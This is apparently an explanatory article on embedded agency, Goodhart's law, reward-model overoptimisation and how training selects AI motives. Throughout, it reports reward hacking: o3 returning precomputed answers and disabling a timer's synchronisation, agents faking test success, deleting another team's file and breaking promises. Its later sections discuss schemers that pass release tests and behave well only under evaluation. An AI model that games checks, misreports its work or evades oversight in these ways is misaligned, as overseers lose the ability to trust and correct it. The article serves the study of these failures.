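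An agent that knows its own program can have trouble reasoning about acts it won't take. Suppose it must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and decides by looking for proofs about what each act would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, it takes the $5. The proved statement is then true, because any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false. Löb's theorem implies that some agents designed this way will find such a proof. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a similar difficulty, because it has to calculate probabilities given an act that the agent may be certain it won't take. Causal decision theory (CDT) has to specify what stays fixed when the act changes, which is hard if a copy of the agent elsewhere is running the same calculation.

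An agent could learn by occasionally trying every act, but this method has limits. The self-driving car, for example, gets different results when it is careful on random days than when everyone knows it is always careful.

Choosing the best action after each observation can also lead to a worse result on average. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If the card is low, showing it costs Alice nothing. But if Alice always shows low cards and Bob understands how she thinks, he will know that a hidden card is high. Alice then loses $1 on every high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, *p* is always 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. The best policy therefore requires Alice to hide a low card, even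 when showing it would save her 25 cents.

"Updateless" decision theories accept this, and require an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything. However, the agent would have to evaluate every policy in every world it might have been in, and it is much smaller than any one of those worlds. For the same reason, an embedded agent cannot include a complete model of its world among its hypotheses, although standard results about Bayesian learning assume that one hypothesis is true. Demski and Garrabrant also list the problem of how an agent could trust a successor more capable than itself.

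*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, so they can treat their own next actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. Its analysis assumes that the agent gives some probability to the true hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) drops that assumption. Its agents consider sets of probability distributions and choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward, including in Newcomb-like problems. So far, the implementation handles only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes.

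## Why can more pressure on a measure make results worse?

Training can push an agent only towards what developers can measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure can fail in several ways, and extra pressure does far more harm in some than in others.

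### Four mechanisms

Demski and Garrabrant list four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had earlier set out with David Manheim. A coach who picks basketball players by height could encounter all four. Regressional Goodhart occurs because height is only partly related to skill. The tallest applicant is probably not the best player, though still likely to be better than a random one. In extremal Goodhart, strong pressure leads to cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. Among a few dozen applicants, taller players may well be better, but the tallest people in a whole country often have a growth disorder that damages their joints.

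Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. People are slightly taller in the morning, so the coach could raise the team's average height by measuring everyone at breakfast, without improving anyone's play. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure, for example by hiding lifts in their shoes.

In a series of posts that builds on *Selection vs Control*, Manheim argues that selection and control fail differently. A selector mainly faces the regressional and extremal problems, and its user can still inspect the selected option and reject it. A controller's actions can also break the link between the measure and the goal, and it may be unable to undo them.

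Coding agents can game the tests that score them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. It also disabled the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

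### When noise dilutes the gain and when it takes over

Suppose each answer has a true value *V*, but developers see only a score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an independent error. If *V* and *X* both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), an answer with a high score *u* has an expected true value of *u*/2, and the other half of the score is expected to be error. For normal distributions with mean 0 and other variances, the expected true value is a fraction Var(*V*)/(Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)) of the score.

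The best of 1,000 answers by this score has an average *U* of 4.6 and an average *V* of 2.3. Choosing by *V* directly would give an average *V* of 3.2. With a million answers, the average *V* of the top scorer rises to 3.4, so more pressure still helps, but *V* rises only half as much as *U*. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because we can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how much to discount the scores. But if every score is equally noisy, discounting halves them all, which makes our expectations more realistic but doesn't change which answer ranks first.

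The result changes when large errors are much more common than large values. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom looks like a bell curve in the middle but produces extreme results far more often. If the error follows this distribution and *V* is still standard normal, the expected values are:

| Score *U* | Expected *V*, normal error | Expected *V*, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
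| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

A true value near 10 is so improbable that a score of 10 almost always means a large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They suppose that we keep only answers scoring above a threshold, and that we raise the threshold without limit. The expected value then falls back to its average over all answers if:

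- *V* and *X* are independent;
- *V* has a finite mean;
- *X* is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible;
- the tail of *V* is light enough that *t*ᵖ × P(*V* > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows, for some *p* above 1.

They also proved an opposite result. If *V* and the error *X* are independent, *V* has a finite mean but no upper limit, and P(*X* > *t* + 1)/P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero, the expected value of *V* grows without limit as the pressure increases. If the error's tail shrinks by a constant factor per unit, the result is intermediate. For example, when that factor is *e* and *V* is standard normal, the expected value levels off at 1.

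El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the discrepancy between a measure and its goal determines whether over-optimising the measure is useless or harmful to the goal. When errors are independent of value, however, the answers that pass the threshold are never worse on average than answers picked at random, because a better answer always has a better chance of passing. Selection can do worse than random only if bad answers tend to get the larger errors, as when cheating earns more points than honest work.

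### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on this question. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

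They plotted the gain in gold score, *R*, against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-*n* would peak at *d* = 2, or about 150 samples, with a gain of one standard deviation. At *d* = 4 the gain would be zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

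Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar effect, so we cannot use divergence to compare optimisation pressure across methods. Something other than regressional Goodhart must have contributed to the fall in gold score, because if the proxy were just the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy.

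The models in that experiment were small by present standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how much pressure a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, *K* is the allowed divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit exists because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and carry no information about the rest. Once *K* exceeds roughly ln(*pM*), further divergence gives the optimiser room to move but no information about where to go.

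*M* ranged from 600 to 300,000. With error-free labels, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. A curve based on ln *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but peak gain grows slowly with *M* under both. If it is proportional to √(ln *M*), doubling the gain achieved with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion.

### Errors that training can find

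Developers now often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. The reward is usually 0 or 1, so it has no extreme values and the heavy-tailed argument does not apply, but training can still go badly wrong.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the number of errors a checker makes matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. If a checker randomly accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. A checker that randomly reverses 40% of its verdicts therefore leaves a fifth of the signal, which still favours right answers. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark,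 compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

Errors that a model can trigger are much worse. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker for some arithmetic tasks also accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was instead to open with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage, because using it earned too little reward. The model must also produce the trigger occasionally before training can reinforce it, which happens easily with some triggers. One AI judge tended to approve answers that began like a chain of reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

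*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates one reason why the structure of errors matters. Its experiments kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers constant but varied how many questions had the same wrongly accepted answer. Hacking increased as more questions shared the same wrong answer. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, so it depends on many questions reinforcing a single habit in the same weights.

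A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi describe training in which an AI judge gave credit for each criterion it judged that an answer met. A reference panel of models then rechecked the credits. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge there was no such rise, but the panel still rejected some new credits throughout.

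### Too many samples

Pressure can also increase after training, when developers use best-of-*n* sampling with a larger *n*. Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly except that the top 1% exploit its faults and are worthless. Every other answer is worth its rank, from 0 for the worst to 0.99. The expected value of the best of *n* is then

(*n*/(*n* + 1)) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

A single answer is worth 0.49 on average, the highest-scoring of 10 is worth 0.81, and the highest-scoring of 100 is worth 0.36. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is worth almost nothing, because a sample that large nearly always includes a worthless answer with a top score.

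*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on how true reward varies with the score, best-of-*n* has at most one such turning point. This makes the best *n* easier to look for, but HedgeTune, the paper's method for finding it, needs some answers whose true reward is known.

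### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety tests in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with those Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

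| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in the table could be due to chance, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large for that.

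A model may cheat rarely because its training was light, because the checkers used in training had few faults to exploit, or because its developers penalised cheating. The gap in cheating rates therefore may not reflect a difference in how hard developers pushed their models. Models that cheat at the same rate can also have different motives.

Models' cheating rates can change a lot even when their weights stay the same. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Strict instructions not to cheat, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated, compared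 with 94% of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

The test environment also affects how often agents use exploits. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which more secure graders reduced exploits by tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success at the tasks. AISI treats the cheating rates in its own study as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. To measure the effect of pressure, researchers would have to train the same model for different lengths of time on the same tasks and rewards, and test every version in the same way.

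### Limiting the pressure

The simplest remedy is to stop at the peak, which in the sampling example means drawing about 10 answers. But developers can only find the peak by measuring true quality, and they adopted the proxy because measuring it was expensive. A stopping point from one run may also not suit the next. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, some models settled on empty answers within about 170 training steps, while in two others reward and true performance diverged at about steps 250 and 450. Hacking can also fail at first, fade and then return, so its absence early in a run is weak evidence that it won't appear later.

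Developers can instead subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like early stopping. The gold score levelled off sooner, but at any given divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that the result may depend on their settings. A penalty also discourages useful changes, and Gupta and Joshi report that it can turn the delay caused by random checking errors into a permanent loss of accuracy.

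Such a penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a million wrongly earns 10,000 points. A model that gives this answer once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 10 points, at a divergence of only 0.006 nats, even if its other answers don't improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. This result does not require error and value to be independent. If they are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, gradually removing the penalty makes the expected value grow without limit.

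The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by just 0.026. Heavy-tailed error is therefore more a risk for future rewards than an explanation of the failures seen so far.

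A third option is to choose at random among good answers instead of taking the best. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which draws from the top fraction of what a trusted original model would produce. In the sampling example, drawing evenly from the top 10% gives an expected value of 0.85, slightly more than the best of 10. No answer becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome cannot rise above one in 100,000, however high its proxy score.

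This protection makes results worse when the proxy is right. If the top 1% in the example really were the best answers, the top 10% would average 0.95 and the best of 1,000 would average 0.999. The protection also depends on the original model. If a tenth of that model's answers involve cheating and those answers score highest, the top 10% consists entirely of cheating. Risks also add up over a long task. An agent that makes 100 such decisions, each with a 10% chance of a worthless result, will almost certainly get at least one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a related method that draws *n* answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. When Aouad and colleagues tried a similar weighting, the peak gain grew just as slowly with data as it did for ordinary best-of-*n*.

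*From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers, on which the reward model is least reliable. With this method, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as *n* grew. The size of the penalty is hard to set, because too large a penalty also rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual.

None of these methods fixes the faults in the measure, so some developers add occasional checks that they trust. In the arithmetic experiments, using a correct checker at every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing complete collapse required the correct checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes auditing some answers to correct the direction of each update. This reduced hacking and increased correctness in simple decision problems, which are much easier to audit than a coding agent's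 work.

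## Can an AI's motivations be predicted from what training selects?

A coding agent that cheats may want a high score on everything it does, or may only have learned to edit failing tests. In the essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris try to predict such motives from the process that trains and selects an AI.

### The behavioural selection model

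A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that affects its actions, and its influence is how much those actions depend on it. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest measuring influence by disabling the pattern and calculating the KL divergence between the AI's altered and normal choices. If an agent edits a failing test 30% of the time, but only 5% of the time with one circuit switched off, that circuit's influence in that situation is about 0.2 nats. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence.

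The model combines an evolutionary idea with a decision-theoretic one. The first is that a pattern spreads to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to gain influence. The second is that a motive for some result X favours the actions the agent expects to lead to X. We can therefore often predict how much influence a motive will gain without listing the actions the agent would choose. Training selects for a motive for X if a capable agent pursuing X would, along the way, bring about whatever gives that motive more influence.

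A motive here is only a description of what an AI does, and it need not correspond to anything inside the network. Even "put a closing bracket after an opening one" counts as a motive. Any behaviour can be described by some set of motives, just as it can by some utility function, so the predictions depend on which motives we consider.

### The coding agent's motives

Mallen and Shlegeris draw the coding agent's training as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In outline, it runs:

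actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after release → long-term outcomes.

Reward leads to influence because training strengthens the patterns behind the rewarded actions.

Suppose an episode has ten tests, worth one point each, and a reward model that awards up to 5 points. One of the tests is wrong, and the reward model gives the fifth point only for a flattering summary. An agent that writes the code its developers want, and summarises it without flattery, passes nine tests and gets 4 points from the reward model. Its reward is 13 out of a possible 15.

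| Motive | What it aims at | Reward | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, influence after release, or a close cause of them | 15 | Keeps following whatever incentives it faces |
| Schemer | A long-term outcome that influence would help to bring about | 15 | Tries to gain lasting power |
| Mixture of narrow motives | Several causes of reward, such as passing every test and pleasing the reward model | 15 | Depends on the mixture |
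| Intended motive | Code that does what the developers want | 13 | Does what the developers want |

The schemer earns reward to gain influence later, as in the argument for deceptive alignment. The mixture's separate aims together earn a perfect score, so it needs no concept of reward. A model with the intended motive loses 2 points because it will not write special code for the incorrect test or flatter the reward model. It would score as well as the others if the reward were flawless.

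Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent might want a high reward number in the log files. If it can edit the log directly, doing so won't strengthen the motive, because training uses a different copy of the number. If it can raise the number only by passing tests, training will strengthen the motive.

Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that schemers are quite as fit as the graph implies. A schemer might try to copy its weights to another computer, or deliberately do poor work on safety research, and either could reduce its influence. It might also mistake a test for a real chance to seize power. A schemer can also have different goals in different contexts. Claude 3 Opus rarely schemed, but it did so to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own harmlessness in others.

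Mixtures of narrow motives do badly on unfamiliar tasks. When a new kind of task appears in training, an agent with such a mixture has no narrow motive suited to it, so training strengthens any general motive that already leads to the right action. This disadvantage mostly disappears if developers use only a handful of reward functions, because one narrow motive for each would be enough.

Developers can encourage the intended motive by making the reward more accurate or by changing their instructions to match the reward. In the second method, called inoculation prompting, they might tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to disobey. A flawed reward could also change an AI's beliefs instead of its motives. An agent that wants to please its developers, and loses points for refusing to hard-code an answer, might come to believe that they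 want hard-coded answers. It would stop hard-coding if they convinced it otherwise, whereas a reward-seeker would continue for as long as hard-coding was rewarded.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) points out that a distorted version of the intended goals could also survive training. Graders can tell more easily whether an AI finished a task than whether it was honest, so training may instil helpfulness more reliably than honesty. Kokotajlo also imagines an AI that is instructed to act in humanity's interest but spends most of its training on research for its company. If it took time to ask whether that research was good for humanity, it would have less time for its tasks and would score lower. Training would therefore favour the convenient belief that the research is fine.

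### What favours one motive over another

Several motives can earn the maximum reward, so we cannot predict from reward alone which one training will produce. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the problem to Bayesian inference, where fitness is the evidence and the prior is everything else that makes a motive more or less likely. If the intended motive starts out 100 times as likely as reward-seeking, and reward-seeking's better scores multiply its relative odds by 20, the intended motive is still five times as likely.

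Pretraining is one source of such a prior. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without using hacks that would have earned reward, because they never tried them, and so they stay closer to their pretraining text. Developers also describe the behaviour they want in documents that the model may learn, which could make the intended motive more likely. Both effects may weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning.

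Other arguments concern the network itself. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general motive can take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones. A counting argument favours schemers over fitness-seekers, because a vast number of long-term goals would each give a reason to scheme. Speed favours narrow habits most and schemers least, because a schemer has to work out why reward serves its goal, a fitness-seeker can skip that step, and a narrow habit is faster still. A schemer that only ever pursues reward during training might turn into a reward-seeker as it loses the unused parts of its motivation.

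These arguments conflict, and nobody has measured the size of the effects they describe. The counting argument is especially hard to use because it counts goals, while training selects settings of the weights. Most long-term goals could be schemers' goals even if few settings produced a schemer. Singular learning theory offers a way to count settings, but nobody has applied it to motives.

### Selection by developers

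Developers can remove reward-seekers before release with tests, such as credibly offering a model reward for doing harm, but an agent that wants to be released will try to pass them. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect schemers to fail these tests less often than reward-seekers.

Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 60 are reward-seekers, 30 have the intended motive and 10 are schemers. A test rejects 90% of the reward-seekers, 5% of the models with the intended motive and 10% of the schemers. On average, 6 reward-seekers, 28.5 models with the intended motive and 9 schemers remain. The test raises the share of models with the intended motive from 30% to 66%, but it also raises the share of schemers from 10% to 21%.

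Repeated testing can also teach a model what a test looks like. If developers train against something that closely resembles their evaluations, the model may learn to behave well only in evaluations. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Grading an agent's individual steps instead of its results would weaken motives that aim at results, but a scheming AI would produce the steps that graders like. Examining the network's internal activity is more promising, because an AI may have little control over how that activity looks. Developers can still accidentally defeat this approach by optimising against it.

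### When would reward-seeking emerge?

An AI can score well without thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to work out when training should still favour such thinking. In the model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score, and whichever is doing better becomes more common.

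Suppose that reward-seeking reasoning appears in 1% of attempts and succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 40% for ordinary attempts. If its log odds rise each round by the difference in success rates, 0.2, it will make up half of all attempts after 23 rounds. But ordinary attempts get nearly all the practice at first, and if their success rate reaches 60% within those 23 rounds, reward-seeking stops spreading.

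The number of training environments matters because progress in one can carry over to others. If a tenth of each environment's rise in reward-seeking carries over to every other environment, training in 11 environments doubles the speed at which reward-seeking grows, and it appears in half of all attempts after about 12 rounds. Skills that work in only one environment improve no faster than they would if it were the only one. In the essay's simulations, training in enough different environments made up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Each tenfold fall in that probability required multiplying the number of environments by roughly the same factor.

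This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills. The simulations also assume that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help reward-seeking attempts, an assumption the essay calls probably quite unrealistic. It proposes testing the assumptions on small language models, where researchers could measure each quantity separately.

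### Does learning to cheat spread?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat in training becomes worse in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 attempt by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI to reproduce the work, describes the design. The Anthropic team first told the model about three ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. One was to exit the program with a success code before any test ran. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, and tested it on six unrelated evaluations. The models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways, including sabotage and cooperating with malicious users.

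Golechha and colleagues easily reproduced cheating in four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, but found broader misalignment harder to reproduce. Among models that had learned how to cheat from documents, the average misalignment score was 10.0% and 12.8% in two runs of the smallest model, and about 6% in two runs of a larger one. Most of the increase came from a single evaluation, Frame Colleague, on which one run reached 65%. The documents also raised the scores of two models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating cannot explain the whole effect.

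Some of these models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This happened more often when training included a penalty for moving away from the original model. The comparison rests on only a few runs, but it is a reason not to infer a model's motives from its written reasoning alone.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) describes an experiment that used no documents about cheating. The researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks with exploitable rewards and let the models discover the exploits. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. The researchers had designed some tasks so that no single trick would always work, but GPT-OSS learned to replace the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success.

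Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but not all. Their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment evaluations stayed close to zero. The exception was that Kimi sometimes failed an evaluation about disrupting a monitor, as it had before training. The researchers then tried to cause misalignment by adding an instruction never to cheat, so that cheating would mean disobeying. Cheating fell briefly but then recovered, and the misalignment scores hardly changed.

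Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. In one maze task, for example, a model could have found the exploitable reward function by looking through the files. It rarely looked, though it succeeded when it did. In the behavioural selection model's terms, this looks more like a mixture of narrow motives than a reward-seeker.

Several things could explain the difference from Anthropic's result. The choice of model is probably not the main one, because both models become broadly misaligned after supervised training on examples of insecure code. The documents may have taught Anthropic's model to associate cheating with a bad character, but Anthropic also found misalignment when it described the tricks only in the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that their training may have been too weak, and almost all their tasks involved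 software. A reader of their post says that several earlier attempts to produce misalignment this way failed and were never published.

Researchers also disagree about how the variety of exploits in training affects what a model learns. Golechha and colleagues suspect that more variety would force a model to learn a general tendency to cheat, much as *Physics of RL* predicts for reward-seeking. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that variety might instead teach a model a collection of exploits, while repeating a few tricks might teach it to think of itself as a cheater. Nobody has yet varied the number of exploits while keeping the rest of the training the same.

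A model can also seek reward without adopting a villainous character. In a reply to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a researcher describes a model they studied with OpenAI that often seemed to be a reward-seeker. When it took misaligned actions, its reasoning never showed it playing a bad AI. Evaluations that test for such a character could therefore miss this kind of model.

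### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test of reward-seeking is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved during a training run, in this case one aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

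The researchers trained the model on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents that presented a claim about the grader as true, because a model given the claim in its prompt might disbelieve it or recognise a test. A model that learns that graders like double quotation marks might also use them because it assumes that users like them too. To rule this out, in each set of documents the grader had one preference and a second party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, had the opposite one. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies shows whose preference the model follows.

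For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against every other party. Their preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents. But on two of the four main evaluations, the increase was small and uncertain.

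Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then needed that tool to finish its work.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale used for coding style, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, so it seems to have already been acting as if finishing was what counted. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

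The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi.

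Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that the cheating models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. That seems to conflict with the toolkit Yudelson and Ivanov found in versions of the same two models. The results may be compatible if a model readily switches to a style it believes earns reward but makes little effort to search an unfamiliar environment for an exploit.

The evidence from o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. A failure to find reward-seeking would be hard to interpret, because the method needed a lot of adjustment and models sometimes failed to recall the documents. The o3 evidence also doesn't distinguish an AI that wants approval for its own sake from a schemer, since both try to satisfy the grader while it is monitoring them.

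Newer models show signs of similar reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Suppressing such awareness in Claude Fable 5 lowered its reward. But according to extracts from Anthropic's system card in the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, this mainly affected style and presentation and caused no egregious rise in misalignment.

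### Turner's view of reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and rejects the usual view that reward is something an AI is trying to get. For instance, the circuit that makes a trash-collecting AI grab trash need not represent reward. Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Turner also argues that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, because it serves to change the agent rather than to rate how good each outcome is.

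*When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that simple training can produce an agent that does pursue reward. Suppose an agent plays a game with two options, where the better one occasionally changes, and has learned to switch after five failures in a row. This could be a fixed habit or the result of a calculation. If there is a 4% chance that the better option has just changed, and the better option fails half the time while the other always fails, each failure doubles the odds of a change, and after the fifth a change is more likely than not. A network that learned to make this calculation would be choosing whichever option it expected to bring the most reward, even though the training algorithm has no model of the game.

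Mallen and Shlegeris's account allows for both views. The circuits that Turner describes would be a mixture of narrow motives, which is one of the three outcomes that can earn the most reward. The disagreement is about whether varied training eventually replaces such a mixture with something more general. The o3 results suggest that training can at least make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about reward, which circuits for particular tasks would not explain. These results do not refute Turner's prediction, because the model might follow the grader as a means to something else.

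### Where the model stops working

The behavioural selection model compares motives by their fitness over the whole of training, but the order of events may also matter. If an AI tries a crude hack early on and loses reward for it, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how the strategies a model happens to try first can gain a lasting advantage. Mallen and Shlegeris think such path dependence is somewhat plausible, and that the behavioural selection model would be of little help if the dependence is strong.

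Another gap is reflection, since an AI that reasons for long enough about what it wants could arrive at preferences that training never directly favoured, much as people adopt ideals that evolution did not select. The graph is also based on the assumption that developers shape an AI mainly by rewarding its behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that a large workforce of advanced AIs may eventually build new systems in much finer detail, which could make those systems' motives nearly impossible to predict from selection.

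## Could AI systems come under natural selection after release?

Developers decide which models to train and release, but after release many other people decide which systems to use, copy and change. If altered copies spread at different rates, AI systems could evolve in ways that no developer chose. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction) do not require genes, so several parts of an AI system could meet them.

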